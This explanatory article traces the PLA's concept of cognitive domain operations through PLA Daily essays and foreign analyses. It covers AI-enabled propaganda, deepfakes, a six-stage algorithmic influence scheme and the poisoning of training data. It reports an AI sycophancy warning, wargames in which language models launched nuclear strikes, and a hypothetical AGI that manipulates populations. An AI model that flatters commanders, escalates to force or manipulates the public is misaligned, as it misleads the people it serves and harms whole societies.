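# PLA Daily on cognitive domain operations and AI-enabled influence

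## What are cognitive domain operations, and how did PLA Daily come to write about them?

Cognitive domain operations (认知域作战) is the Chinese military's name for actions, in peace or war, that aim to change what an opponent perceives, believes or decides. The opponent may be a head of government, a field commander, a private soldier or a voter. Chinese military authors distinguish the "cognitive domain" of perception, knowledge, emotion, belief and decision from a physical domain of weapons and terrain and an information domain of data and networks. Many also use the term "cognitive warfare" (认知战). Naganuma (長沼, 2025), an author at Japan's defence ministry, compares Chinese and Western writing in *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴* and finds no clear difference between the two terms. Western governments would call most of this influence operations, meaning organised efforts to shape a foreign audience's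 attitudes or behaviour. The Chinese concept also includes making enemy commanders decide slowly or wrongly, which falls outside influence operations.

Much of the public discussion has taken place in PLA Daily (解放军报), the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese Communist Party's armed forces. The earliest PLA Daily essay on the cognitive domain that Naganuma cites is from August 2003. By mid-2022, the newspaper was publishing such essays every few weeks.

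### A newspaper's theory page

PLA Daily publishes its theory essays on a page called "Military Forum" (军事论坛). The page for 7 May 2020 lists its editor's name and a webmail address, and carries a rubric that translates as "contending views" (PLA Daily, 2020). One essay on that page warns that military AI may lead rival states into an arms race that none of them wants, that an enemy may poison the data an algorithm depends on, and that faster decisions may tempt both sides to strike first. Eleven months earlier, the same page ran an essay on how to "design" future wars that quotes Mao Zedong in support (PLA Daily, 2019). Officers and military academics write these essays under their own names. Zeng Huafeng, whose work comes up repeatedly below, teaches at the National University of Defense Technology, and Guo Yunfei heads the PLA's Information Engineering University.

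An essay in PLA Daily has passed an editor at the military's own newspaper, so its argument presumably lies within what the leadership will tolerate in public, but it binds no one. A defence white paper, by contrast, is a government statement, and combat regulations bind the troops. The PLA does not publish those regulations, and some of its professional journals circulate only internally. The RAND researchers Burke, Gunness and colleagues argue in *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts* that the best indication of how the PLA would fight comes from the operational concepts it develops under the Party's strategic guidelines, since there is no recent PLA combat to study. An essay may popularise such a concept, anticipate one, or argue for something the leadership never adopts, and a reader cannot tell which from the newspaper page alone.

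The contributors also disagree with one another. In a November 2019 essay, Liang Song tried to clear the "fog" from the study of the word "domain" (域), which some writers use for a field such as politics or economics and others for a dimension in the American sense. Naganuma cites the essay and observes that Chinese writers have no unified view or authoritative standard for the word. In August 2021 Mao Weihao doubted that brain science would be put to military use soon, while other contributors were promoting it.

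### An American term

Small Wars Journal's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025) credits the PLA with introducing cognitive warfare over a decade ago and adds that there is still no common understanding of it. The vocabulary, at least, is older and American. In the 1990s, US military thinkers were working on "command and control warfare", which meant breaking an enemy's ability to direct forces while protecting one's own. They drew on John Boyd's model of decision-making as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. In his model, the side that disrupts the other's loop while keeping its own intact gains the advantage. Naganuma recounts that the phrase "cognitive war" had appeared in the American literature by the late 1990s but did not catch on.

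The term "cognitive domain" comes from network-centric warfare, the theory that a force whose sensors, commanders and weapons share one network will see and act faster than its enemy. *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019) traces the term to a July 2001 Pentagon report to Congress, which listed it alongside the physical and information domains. A 2005 Pentagon text described four overlapping domains. Its cognitive domain was the mind of the person fighting, including intangibles such as leadership, morale, unit cohesion, training, experience and situational awareness. The text placed a society's culture, values, attitudes and beliefs in a separate social domain.

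Naganuma notes that the cognitive domain now includes much of what the Pentagon once called the social domain. Americans coined the term for what goes on in a soldier's or commander's head during a battle, and Chinese writers broadened it to cover what a whole population believes about its government.

### Attacking the mind

Chinese authors could draw on older ideas to fill out the wider term. Classical Chinese strategy has a phrase for "attacking the mind" (攻心) and an ideal of subduing the enemy without fighting. Guo's June 2020 essay, which Chinascope's *PLA* translates into English, begins the history of cognitive combat with tribal leaders who used drums and stamping feet to raise their own side's spirits and frighten the other. It then moves on to written denunciations of the enemy and, later, the wartime BBC. Chen, Li and colleagues at the Air Force Early Warning Academy give a more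 academic history in *认知域作战主要样式演进与发展趋势* (陈, 李, 2024). They describe an early form built on stratagem, then public opinion warfare built on propaganda and the mass media, and now a form built on algorithms.

A closer precursor is the "three warfares" of psychological, public opinion and legal warfare. Chang (張, 2022) writes in *中國大陸軍媒對臺認知作戰之研析* that the Party's Central Committee and its Central Military Commission approved these in 2003, giving the military's own media an important role. PLA Daily is one of those media, so foreign readers cannot rule out that a boastful essay is meant for them. In *中共認知戰操作策略與我國因應作為*, the Taiwanese researcher Lin (林, 2021) reads the PLA's 2003 regulations on political work as making psychological warfare the core of the three, with public opinion warfare guiding what people think and legal warfare using the law as a weapon, both for psychological effect.

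Beauchamp-Mustafaga classes cognitive domain operations as a form of psychological warfare, which the PLA in turn places under information operations. Wu (吳, 2023), in *中共戰略支援部隊的認知作戰能力析議*, likewise finds continuity and overlap between information warfare, the three warfares and the newer term. But the new term also combined psychological warfare, which belonged to the PLA's political officers, with the American idea of a cognitive domain, which had come in through the study of sensors, networks and command.

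### From sensors to societies, 2003 to 2020

That second origin is clear in the first essay, which Chen Bingyan published in PLA Daily on 26 August 2003. It discussed the cognitive domain of "informatized" war, the PLA's term for war that depends on information technology. Chen referred to network-centric warfare and divided cognitive superiority into perception, knowledge, psychology and decision-making, with the first three supporting the fourth. A December 2003 article in a sister paper, China Defence News, took up the same four kinds, and Iida (飯田) explains what each involved in *中国が推進する認知戦の姿*. Good sensors gave superiority in perception, and trained people who could operate advanced weapons gave superiority in knowledge. Political education and training steadied the minds of the troops, and fast processing of information gave superiority in decision-making. Nearly all of this concerns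 the condition of one's own forces, and little of it concerns foreign publics.

They had moved to the centre by 16 June 2014, when PLA Daily printed an interview in which Zeng Huafeng spoke of seizing "mind superiority" (制脑权) in future wars. The phrase follows the pattern of air superiority and sea superiority; some translators prefer "brain control". Beauchamp-Mustafaga draws four tactics from the interview:

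- manipulating perception through propaganda narratives;
- cutting off historical memory, so that the targets become open to new values;
- changing the paradigm of thinking, by working on elites until their ideology shifts;
- deconstructing symbols, in order to challenge a national identity.

Zeng's list of tactics describes what he thought Washington had done to others, and might do to China, at least as much as it sets out a plan of attack. The ideas behind it appear in a book on mind superiority that he and Shi Haiming published the same year. According to Lin, Zeng and Shi blamed the Soviet collapse partly on a slow American assault on what Soviet citizens believed, and they thought social media had played a similar role in the Arab uprisings. Mind superiority soon attracted notice abroad, and Tsuchiya (2015), in *ニューロ・セキュリティ*, compared the Chinese idea with American writing on "mind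 wars".

The full phrase "cognitive domain operations" appeared a year after the interview, in an essay by Wang Zhaowen and Fu Minghua dated 28 July 2015, which Naganuma considers probably the PLA's first use of it. Wang and Fu wrote that the essence of such operations was to act jointly in the physical, information and cognitive domains to seize the initiative over the will, ideas, psychology and thinking of people, organisations and states. Because this definition includes the physical domain, a missile test or a naval exercise could count as a cognitive operation if its purpose was to affect minds. In November 2016 Chen Guoqiang applied the phrase to a particular service, writing in PLA Daily about building the capability among airborne troops.

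On 17 October 2017 Zhu Xueling and Zeng went further, proposing to use information and popular cultural products as weapons against people's attitudes and will, and even against a country's ideology, traditions and social system. The targets ranged from individuals to nations and beyond.

Secondary accounts differ over where Zeng defined "cognitive space", the term Zeng used for the contested area. Beauchamp-Mustafaga cites the 2017 essay for a definition of it as the area where feelings, perception, understanding, beliefs and values exist, and where people decide by reasoning. The definition comes with a list of intangibles (leadership, morale, cohesion, training and experience, situational awareness) that follows the Pentagon's 2005 list almost item by item and adds public opinion. Lin also cites the 2017 essay, but for different wording, an invisible space of emotion, will, belief and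 values. Naganuma gives nearly the same wording as Lin but cites the 2014 interview. The most likely explanation seems to be that Zeng gave the shorter definition in 2014 and repeated it in 2017 alongside the longer one.

Guo's essay of 2 June 2020 moved the argument from media to the brain itself. Qiushi, the Party's leading theoretical journal, republished it, which gave it a wider political readership than most such pieces get. Guo foresaw four uses of brain science: reading information out of the brain, imitating the brain in machines, controlling it with outside stimuli such as electricity and magnetism, and strengthening it in one's own soldiers. The sentences about "brain control" are the most quotable, but the last third of the essay is much more cautious. There Guo writes that theory and technology are still at an exploratory stage, that many hurdles remain before laboratory work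 can be used on the battlefield, and that research on human subjects needs ethical rules. Guo also asks for more research money and more theory, which suggests that Guo did not think the PLA had these capabilities yet.

### The concept as the 2022 essays have it

PLA Daily ran at least seven essays on cognitive domain operations between mid-May and early October 2022, judging by those that Naganuma cites. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February, and Chinese commentators soon interpreted the war in these terms. About three weeks into the fighting, a commentary by Li Minghai (李) in the newspaper Global Times, *认知域正成为未来智能化混合战争主战场*, called cognitive domain operations the essence of the conflict and cited speeches by Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky as examples. The invasion probably helps to explain the cluster of essays, although they had been growing more frequent before it.

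Liu Shuguang's essay of 5 October 2022 on the "basic tasks" of cognitive domain operations offers the most useful definition. Liu describes a confrontation in consciousness and thinking that goes on in peace as well as in war. One side selects, processes and passes on information to influence judgements, change perceptions and win people over, and ultimately to steer the real situation in its own favour. Liu therefore treats a changed mind as a means, and measures success by what then happens in the world. Because the definition includes selecting information, it covers carefully chosen true information as well as forgeries.

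Naganuma compiles the rest of the scheme from several writers, none of whom describes all of it. Operators arrange text, images, sound and video into narratives, or falsify them outright, and spread them through digital media. AI and data analysis increasingly help to produce and target this material, and some writers expect brain science to be used too. The military aims these writers describe are to break an enemy force's will, lower its morale, mislead its decisions and temporarily disable its ability to fight. The civilian aims are broader: to make people lose trust in their government, split public opinion, set groups against each other, undermine a society's values and, at the extreme, overthrow the state.

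Wu Jiaxi's June 2022 article on hybrid war gives the longest list of participants. It includes government bodies, news organisations, companies, research institutes, schools and civic groups, as well as individuals such as politicians, journalists, actors, doctors, teachers and online influencers. Naganuma expects the military participants to include the psychological warfare units of the former Strategic Support Force and possibly the militia, but infers this from evidence other than Wu's article. Zhao Quanhong's July 2022 essay identifies the targets as an adversary's leaders and senior officials, troops, social elites and general public.

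Wu writes that the goal is to make the opponent submit without a fight or, failing that, to make victory certain with very little fighting. Naganuma stresses the second goal. Western studies tend to treat cognitive warfare as an attack on social trust, and Naganuma thinks they overlook how much PLA writers want it to contribute to military victory.

### Persuading audiences and out-deciding commanders

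These essays use the word "cognitive" for two different activities. One is persuasion, which means getting soldiers, voters or elites to believe something or to stop believing it. It descends from propaganda and the three warfares. The other is gaining an advantage in decision-making, which aims to make an enemy commander see less, understand later and choose worse. This idea descends from Boyd's loop and Chen Bingyan's four superiorities.

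Some texts clearly belong to the second kind. In October 2019 Chai Shan and Ma Quan argued in PLA Daily that a force that speeds up its own decisions compresses the enemy's cognitive space. Iida's summary of Chinese thinking includes "cognitive suppression", in which a force hides its movements or uses large numbers of drones to defeat the enemy's reconnaissance. This keeps the enemy from knowing what is going on, without sending a message to any audience. Iida lists it next to "cognitive shaping", in which a force feeds the enemy false information.

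More often, authors combine the two. Wu Zhonghe and Zhu Xiaoning's September 2022 essay centers on the military decision chain, but Naganuma cites it for the aim of destroying an enemy society's value system. In *俄乌冲突中的认知域对抗*, Chu and Zhu (储, 朱, 2024), from Zeng's university, define cognitive domain operations by results that include social disorder, mistaken decisions, collapsing morale and the fall of a regime. A concept this broad has some appeal, since one term covers the work of propagandists, electronic warfare officers and staff planners.

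The PLA's capabilities are hard to judge because progress in persuading a foreign public is poor evidence of progress in out-deciding an opposing commander, and vice versa. Persuasion requires linguists, media accounts and an understanding of what the public already partly believes, and its results are slow and hard to measure. Out-deciding a commander requires sensors, jammers, decoys and quick staff work, and the PLA can test it in an exercise.

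### The term in official documents

The concept has been much slower to appear in official texts than in the newspaper. China's defence white paper of July 2019 discusses "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. Naganuma finds nothing in it on cognitive domain operations, though it was published four years after Wang and Fu's essay and five after Zeng's interview. In his report to the Party Congress of October 2022, Xi Jinping called for combat capabilities in new domains and of new kinds to make up a larger share of the total. On 22 February 2023 Liu Haijiang wrote in PLA Daily that these new domains include the cognitive one. This interpretation of Xi's phrase may well be right, but it may also be a way for specialists to present their subject as part of a priority that Xi had left open. The plainest endorsement that Naganuma reports came from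 outside the military. In October 2023 the Party committee of the state broadcaster, China Media Group, met to study Xi's instructions on propaganda work and called for a stronger ability to win the international "public opinion war and cognitive war". Naganuma describes this as a rare case of a Party or government body using such language in public.

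## What part do the essays give to AI, data and algorithms?

Within months of the 2019 white paper, contributors to PLA Daily were connecting cognitive domain operations with intelligentized warfare. On 24 December 2019, the newspaper published an essay by Dong Zhiqiang on how to win an intelligentized war in the cognitive domain, which Dong took to include perception, judgement and decision-making. Naganuma links the revived interest in cognition to the PLA's wish to use AI and related technologies to make its decisions faster and more accurate. Alongside this aim for its own headquarters, the PLA developed an ambition to use the same technology to influence how people abroad think.

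Naganuma finds that the essays mention AI, big data, cloud computing, quantum communication, blockchain, brain science and neuroscience, though it is hard to see how some of these would affect anyone's beliefs. The essays' more specific claims concern four tasks: learning about the target, making the material, getting it to the right people and checking whether it worked.

### From profile to feedback

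The most concrete claim about profiling concerns military commanders. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026), in the PLA Daily essay *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, write that algorithms can analyze large amounts of communications data to identify an opposing commander's personal style of command. Such a profile might show, for example, that a general tends to commit reserves early. Zhang and Meng treat it as one part of the battlefield picture that AI assembles for their own side's commander, and they do not suggest sending the opposing general a message.

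The claims about civilian audiences are vaguer. Naganuma cites a July 2022 essay by Mao Weihao and Qin Dongyang on the contest of narratives in a "post-truth era" for the point that AI, big data and cloud computing are important in cognitive operations. Naming big data as a tool does not explain which data would reveal what a population is ready to believe.

The essays are more specific about forgery. On 28 September 2021 Li Tianxia and Li Zonghui discussed deepfakes, or convincing AI-generated forgeries, and included voices, video, images, text and handwriting. Their title refers to psychological confrontation in strategic decision-making, so their intended target may well be a leader or a senior staff officer. Forging handwriting makes more sense in that setting, since a forged signature can matter a good deal to a headquarters but rarely matters on social media. Lu Jie and Tan Heyi wrote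 about the wider public in their essay of 17 May 2022 on the weaponisation of information. According to Naganuma, they describe deepfakes as one such weapon and say the results include a divided public that no longer trusts its government.

Also on 17 May 2022, People's Daily Online carried an essay by Liang Xiaobo whose title calls cognitive domain operations the new main battlefield of "language confrontation". Naganuma cites the website, not PLA Daily, but the site also republishes articles from other outlets, so the essay may have appeared elsewhere first. Language is a practical problem for the PLA because operators who post in a foreign language, or in the wrong variety of Chinese, are easy to spot. Observers recognised mainland material aimed at Taiwan in August 2022 partly because Beijing's Mandarin differs from the language people use on the island. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith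 (2024), in *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions*, report that the PLA has spent at least five years building collections of foreign-language text to train machine translation. Naganuma expects that Chinese cognitive operations would become considerably harder to counter if generative AI removed the language problem.

Two PLA Daily essays discuss how content reaches its audience. Zhai Chan wrote in November 2021 about information networks as the key to winning cognitive war, and on 18 April 2023 Li Xiaoyang called "intelligent communication" an important arena for cognitive domain operations. The term (智能传播) comes from Chinese media studies and refers to publishing in which algorithms help to write, select and recommend what each user sees. On such a platform, an operator does not need to choose every recipient, because the recommendation system does much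 of the sorting. However, the system often belongs to a foreign company, in which case the operator can try to exploit it but cannot set its rules.

In *人工智能缘何成为战争宣传“双刃剑”？*, a commentary for the website of the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, Guo Bingxin (2026) writes that generative AI is now used to produce war propaganda, distribute it and assess its effects, and makes this work more efficient, covert and precise. Recommendation algorithms often favour extreme and inflammatory material, which makes it possible to saturate a platform with many variants of one message. Guo Bingxin regards this mainly as a danger because it breeds hatred and a desire for revenge and splits society into hostile groups.

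Guo Bingxin also treats the measurement of effects as a weak point. A system that adjusts its content and distribution to an audience's reactions has to read those reactions correctly. An opponent could slip mislabelled examples into its data, so that the system mistakes anger for fear, or war-weariness for high morale. Its later output would match the audience's real mood less and less, and would end up helping the opponent. PLA Daily had printed a similar concern about poisoned data in May 2020, and Guo Bingxin applies it to propaganda.

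Measurement can go wrong even without sabotage. Guo Bingxin opens with AI-generated videos, popular on Chinese social media, of kittens in pink bows firing AK rifles. The videos drew many likes and would have counted as a success by that measure, but some viewers objected that they made a joke of war at a time when combatants in real conflicts had used animals to carry bombs.

Guo Bingxin argues that forgery can also damage the forger's own side, because propaganda exists to win trust and a public surrounded by fakes comes to believe nothing. Guo's example is the Israeli-Palestinian fighting of 2023. Guo says both sides used deepfakes of crying babies to accuse each other of war crimes, and foreign audiences stopped trusting either. This objection is serious for anyone who hopes to win an audience over, but general disbelief could be a good result for Lu and Tan, who count a public's loss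 of faith in its government as a gain.

### Algorithmic cognitive warfare

Chen, Li and colleagues at the Air Force Early Warning Academy group these functions under "algorithmic cognitive warfare" (算法认知战) in a 2024 article, published in a defence technology journal rather than the newspaper. They use the term for the last of three stages in their history of the subject, which they say social media brought about. They say success in the first stage, the age of stratagem, depended on holding the moral advantage, working on key points and defeating the enemy's plans, while success in the second, the age of propaganda, depended on directing the message, having outlets to carry it and using technology to extend its reach.

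The essays describe the new form through three pairings. "Algorithm plus stratagem" is its core support, "algorithm plus content" its key factor and "algorithm plus platform" an important support. The new form therefore still uses the older arts. An algorithm can find the users who respond to a grievance, but somebody still has to decide which grievance to stir up. The authors put stratagem in the core pairing, which suggests that they agree.

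The sequence is neater than actual practice. A missile test can still count as a cognitive operation under Wang Zhaowen and Fu Minghua's 2015 definition, and social media has not made missile tests less frightening. Sorting history by its leading technology also does not show that the latest form changes more minds than earlier ones did. Chen, Li and colleagues expect several trends, including more ideological storytelling and full absorption into hybrid war. The most consequential is that the lines between soldier and civilian, and between war and peace, will fade. This follows fairly directly from their concept, since the platforms are civilian and run all year round. They present the blurring as a development to understand, while Guo Bingxin describes it in almost the same words but counts it among the harms.

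### Chips and brains

Dong Zhiqiang published another essay in PLA Daily on 17 September 2020, three months after Guo Yunfei's essay on brain science. Its title runs from "concealment and confusion" to "attacking chips and controlling brains" (攻芯控脑). "Attacking chips" is a pun on the classical phrase "attacking the mind", because the Chinese word for a chip sounds the same as the word for heart or mind. Naganuma cites the essay for the prospect of controlling brains through drugs that act on the nervous system and through brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between a brain and a computer. In September 2022, Zhang Guangsheng, Li Yongli and Wang Haoxian still included brain science and neuroscience in cognitive domain operations.

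According to Naganuma, Mao Weihao's doubts in August 2021 were about timing. Guo Yunfei's essay had ended with a similar caution, so Mao was closer to Guo, the best-known enthusiast, than it might seem. Mao also did not reject the field outright. Naganuma cites Mao's July 2022 essay with Qin Dongyang for the expectation that brain science and neuroscience will eventually be useful in cognitive operations.

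Another difficulty with these proposals is that they require physical access to the target. A drug has to enter the body, and an interface needs electrodes or at least a headset, so an attacker would need the target to be in custody or unusually cooperative. A forged video, by contrast, can reach a stranger on another continent within minutes. The PLA has much easier access to its own soldiers, so Guo Yunfei's idea of strengthening them is the more plausible military use.

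### After ChatGPT

In an essay on whether AI would dominate the battlefield, Mao Weihao used ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, to consider AI's military applications. PLA Daily printed the essay on 13 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Li Xiaoyang's essay on intelligent communication followed five days later.

Civilian scholars have since made the argument about persuasion more explicitly. In *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响*, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025), of China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, argue that generative AI changes cognitive warfare by producing material quickly and cheaply, which makes many kinds of international actor more effective. It also removes the limits of human authorship, so messages can evolve rapidly and pollute the information environment for a long time. Jia and Wang expect deeper division between states and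 a higher risk of conflict. They argue that the technology helps every side that uses it, and do not present it as a Chinese advantage.

The newspaper's most ambitious essay from this period is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), by two authors at the PLA's National Defense University. One of them, Hu Xiaofeng, held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the newspaper's editor describes as AI on a par with human intelligence. Rong and Hu reject the view that AI merely improves existing weapons, then ask whether AGI would abolish war, deter it, or change its nature.

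On the first question, Rong and Hu do not think AGI would make wars rarer. They start from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's claim that wars begin when states misjudge each other's strength or will, which suggests that AGI could prevent some wars by reducing such mistakes. But they argue that not every war starts from a miscalculation, and that AGI is itself opaque and unpredictable, so it would add an "artificial intelligence fog". They add that accurate predictions may make leaders overconfident, and that if AGI favours the attacker, striking first becomes the best defence.

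Rong and Hu discuss persuasion when they turn to the nature of war. They borrow the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that people act through language and stories, so a machine able to invent stories can alter history. On this view, an AGI that talks with people can build intimate relationships with them and change how they see the world, until they have trouble telling what is real. Someone with bad intentions might then control a population's will to wage war. Rong and Hu also list deepfakes, drones that falsify battlefield conditions, and the shaping of opinion before a conflict starts, and they think recent local wars have shown early signs of this. They then ask whether force is still a necessary part of the definition of war.

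Rong and Hu write this passage as a warning, though it could pass for a programme if quoted alone. Much of it consists of questions or of Harari's ideas, and they present the person who manipulates the public as a wrongdoer. They end by advising readers to study AGI, strengthen oversight, learn to cooperate with AGI and guard against an adversary's surprise use of it. They also insist that AI must stay under human control, and cite wargame research in which language models launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture. An afterword by Ye Chaoyang on the same page further tempers expectations, saying that whenever people think they have covered 90 per cent of the road to general AI, they look back and find they have barely passed 10 per cent.

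### Commanders and their machines

*China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports on a PLA Daily article of 9 June 2026 about the tendency of AI models to agree with their users, even when the user is plainly wrong. The article attributes this tendency to the way developers train models and to user feedback. It warns that in command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, such a model could confirm a choice the commander has already made and leave out the alternatives, which would likely lead to miscalculation, losses and collateral damage.

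The article also warns that a Chinese officer can end up in an "information cocoon", a term often used to criticize social media feeds that show people only what they already like. Such a cocoon could be useful to an operator who wants to harden a foreign public's prejudices, but the officer's forms without any enemy involvement.

Zhang and Meng's essay of 24 November 2026 is much more hopeful about the same partnership. Its title announces a change in the "mode of cognition" in intelligentized war, meaning the way commanders come to understand a battle, not propaganda, as the essays of 2022 might suggest. In their scheme, the machine does the calculations and the human makes the qualitative judgements. AI filters noise from an overload of data, estimates the probability of each of the enemy's possible moves, and offers the commander a workable plan in time rather than a perfect one too late.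 Soldiers, drones and command posts all observe and assess for themselves, so the force can still do both after a strike on its headquarters.

The two pieces differ on how an AI system would respond to a commander's hunch. Zhang and Meng expect that it may recommend the exact opposite, or a plan the commander had never considered, and they count on these differences to produce new ideas. The June article describes a model that would confirm the hunch. Zhang and Meng do not discuss that possibility, although much of the benefit they promise depends on avoiding it.

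A similar disagreement concerns military theory. Rong and Hu doubted that AGI could do much for it, because war is a practical matter and AGI cannot grasp the practical side. In the PLA Daily essay *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* of 17 November, Li Shuwu (2026) wants to use simulations, virtual training grounds and knowledge graphs (databases that record how concepts relate) to put theory into practice. Li Shuwu too writes of widening "cognitive" boundaries, meaning those of the PLA's own theorists.

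None of these three PLA Daily pieces from 2026 is about persuading a foreign audience, though three pieces are too few to show that the newspaper has stopped covering the subject. They fit the impression of Rong and Hu's English translator that Chinese military writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 moved towards practical matters such as procurement, command networks and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

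The military's media did cover AI-made persuasion in 2026, as a domestic nuisance. On the day of the sycophancy article, the PLA's news website 中国军网 (China Military Online) published *利用AI制作生成涉军虚假信息典型案例* (2026), a list of social media accounts that the authorities had punished for AI-generated falsehoods about the armed forces. One account had invented a pregnant woman weeping for a husband killed on a military mission. Another had made up a child who took a supplement, grew taller and got into a military academy, and others had made spoof videos of the defence ministry's spokesperson. The notice does not link any of the cases to a foreign government, and it mentions attracting followers and selling health products as motives.

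## How have analysts outside China read the essays?

Few people outside China read PLA Daily's theory page, so most foreign opinion about cognitive domain operations comes from the handful of analysts who do. They disagree about how much its essays reveal. The boldest interpretation dates from April 2022, and its author has since moderated it.

### Three phases and six technologies

Beauchamp-Mustafaga's September 2019 article divides the PLA's thinking into three phases. In the first, around 2005, authors wrote about how commanders take in information and make decisions in wartime, and did not regard the internet as the main way to reach those commanders. Between 2013 and 2016, the main concern was defence. PLA writers believed that Washington was using the internet, and later social media, to undermine Party rule, and Zeng Huafeng and Shi Haiming developed this fear into a theory of "national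 cognitive security". In the third, authors saw that China could do the same to others and began to discuss influencing enemy populations in peacetime. The evidence for this last step comes from two military journals, China Military Science in 2016 and National Defense in 2019.

The article's definition of cognitive space and Zeng's four tactics come from PLA Daily, but much of the rest comes from technical journals. In one of these journals, researchers at Zeng's university listed six technologies in 2018. Three of them measure an opponent's state of mind, disrupt it with light or microwaves, or strengthen the minds of one's own side. The other three prepare, implant and detect subliminal messages.

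Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged that the capability was very likely at an early stage, because the terminology was inconsistent and PLA authors complained of their own shortcomings. This inference is reasonable, since authors have little reason to invent weaknesses. The article matches the list of technologies to events less carefully. It treats laser incidents near China's base in Djibouti and unexplained illnesses among American consular staff in Guangzhou as indications that China was already using some of these weapons, though it adds that nobody had blamed a particular country for the illnesses. By 2023 Beauchamp-Mustafaga was more guarded, writing that the PLA had used laser weapons but that it was unclear whether it meant them as psychological warfare.

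### Controlling the enemy's will

Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, went much further in *New Tech, New Concepts* (2022), arguing that the core of intelligentized warfare is direct control of the enemy's will, including that of presidents, legislators and commanders. Takagi reasoned that a landing on Taiwan would be difficult and that missile strikes on American forces could bring the United States fully into a long war, so a way to win by acting on people's minds would appeal to Beijing.

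Takagi cites a scenario from a book by the Chinese strategist Pang Hongliang. A tiny unmanned machine, perhaps disguised as a small animal, enters a head of government's rooms. At the right moment, it threatens the leader or the leader's family with weapons, drugs or some still undeveloped form of mind control, and projects the attacker's demands as text, voice or images. Meanwhile, disinformation prepares the public to accept the leader's change of policy.

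Takagi knew the risk of relying on such a book. In 1999 two Chinese air force colonels published *Unrestricted Warfare* as a personal work. The English edition had the subtitle "China's Master Plan to Destroy America", and journalists and policymakers abroad mistook the book for state strategy. Takagi thinks Pang's case is different, because Pang proposed the concept of intelligentized warfare in 2004 and the Chinese government adopted it in 2019. But the government adopted only the general idea. In the white paper it wrote that intelligentized warfare was on the horizon, and Naganuma found nothing there about cognitive domain operations. The adoption therefore doesn't show that officials accept Pang's account of how AI will change war.

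Takagi's historical comparison is a stronger reason for caution. In the 1920s the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet predicted that bombing cities would frighten citizens into demanding peace. Takagi argues that no country surrendered in the Second World War because of strategic bombing, and that AI may disappoint its enthusiasts in the same way. Takagi's follow-up article of July 2022, *The Future of China's Cognitive Warfare*, still reported PLA officers' claims that they would be able to act directly on the enemy's brain, but as claims about the future.

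### The term reaches the Pentagon

Takagi complained that the Pentagon's 2021 report on the Chinese military had discussed intelligentized warfare without mentioning the cognitive domain. This was not quite fair, since a passage from the report quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) lists "cognitive control operations" among the PLA's new concepts. The Pentagon took up "cognitive domain operations" in the next edition, at the end of November 2022. It wrote that the PLA sees AI as a key enabler of the psychological warfare it could use in such operations, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon report warns that China may wield AI* (2022).

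The Pentagon has continued to use the term since. According to Biometric Update, the department's December 2024 report linked cognitive domain operations with deepfakes. A year later, the department wrote that Beijing "almost certainly" considers these operations a key part of its pressure on Taiwan (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025). American intelligence analysts use "almost certainly" for a likelihood of about 95 per cent or more, but outside readers cannot tell whether the judgement is based on secret reporting or on the same published essays.

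### RAND's doubts about the authors

*Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2023), a RAND study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, is the most thorough. Its research ended in December 2021, so it largely predates the cluster of essays in 2022. Beauchamp-Mustafaga weighed each Chinese source by its author's affiliation and expertise, where it appeared and whether the government had funded it, and treated none as authoritative on its own. The study used PLA Daily partly to gauge interest, and its chart of articles mentioning cognitive domain operations, which runs to about 2020, shows no more than 12 a year.

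In this study, "cognitive domain operations" is a catchall for anything that targets the mind. Much of the PLA's own discussion is about using the internet, especially social media, to manipulate foreign opinion. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks this focus likely reflects selection bias, because the Strategic Support Force researchers who work on social media adopted the term early and in ways outsiders can observe. Other authors use the term differently, with Zeng writing about whole societies and Guo Yunfei about individuals and the battlefield. Because of Guo's position, Beauchamp-Mustafaga treats Guo's essay as the dominant view, though not the consensus, at least within the Strategic Support Force.

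The analysis concludes that most of the technologies, even if China acquired them, would be unlikely to change its strategic behaviour fundamentally. The main exception is "cognitive modelling", the attempt to predict an enemy leader's decisions from data about how that person thinks. If Chinese leaders trusted such a model, they might believe they could manage a crisis perfectly and push too far, whether or not the model worked.

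Beauchamp-Mustafaga found the literature inconclusive on whether anyone in power shares the researchers' ambitions. They might represent mainstream PLA thought, or they might be outliers competing for resources. A discussion of the cognitive domain in a new defence white paper, or in a new edition of the textbook *Science of Military Strategy*, would suggest acceptance at higher levels. The National Defense University's 2020 edition already lists a knowledge or cognitive domain (智) but does not discuss it in depth.

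### Algorithms in six stages

In November 2024 the American think tank SCSP published a study of the most technical part of the Chinese debate. Lange, in *Decoding China’s AI-Powered ‘Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare’*, relies mainly on journal articles, several of them by the group at the Air Force Early Warning Academy. In a 2023 article these authors divided an operation into six stages:

1. "User portrait": algorithms sort a population into groups and estimate each person's state of mind.
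2. "Attracting attention": language models produce material to suit what a person feels and needs at that moment.
3. "Suggesting reference": operators make an issue seem to spread naturally, so that people think they have judged it for themselves.
4. "Inducing reaction": recommendation systems gather the people who responded into new groups.
5. "Timely intervention": further messages keep these groups developing in the direction the operators want.
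6. "Supervising gratification": operators measure the satisfaction that members get from watching over themselves and one another, and send test messages to learn how the group works.

Lange stresses how much personal data such a scheme would need, including shopping and travel records, and argues that the records stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management, the hotel company Marriott and the credit bureau Equifax closely fit that need. But those thefts became public between 2015 and 2018, years before the articles appeared. They show that China may have useful data, but not that anyone stole it for this purpose.

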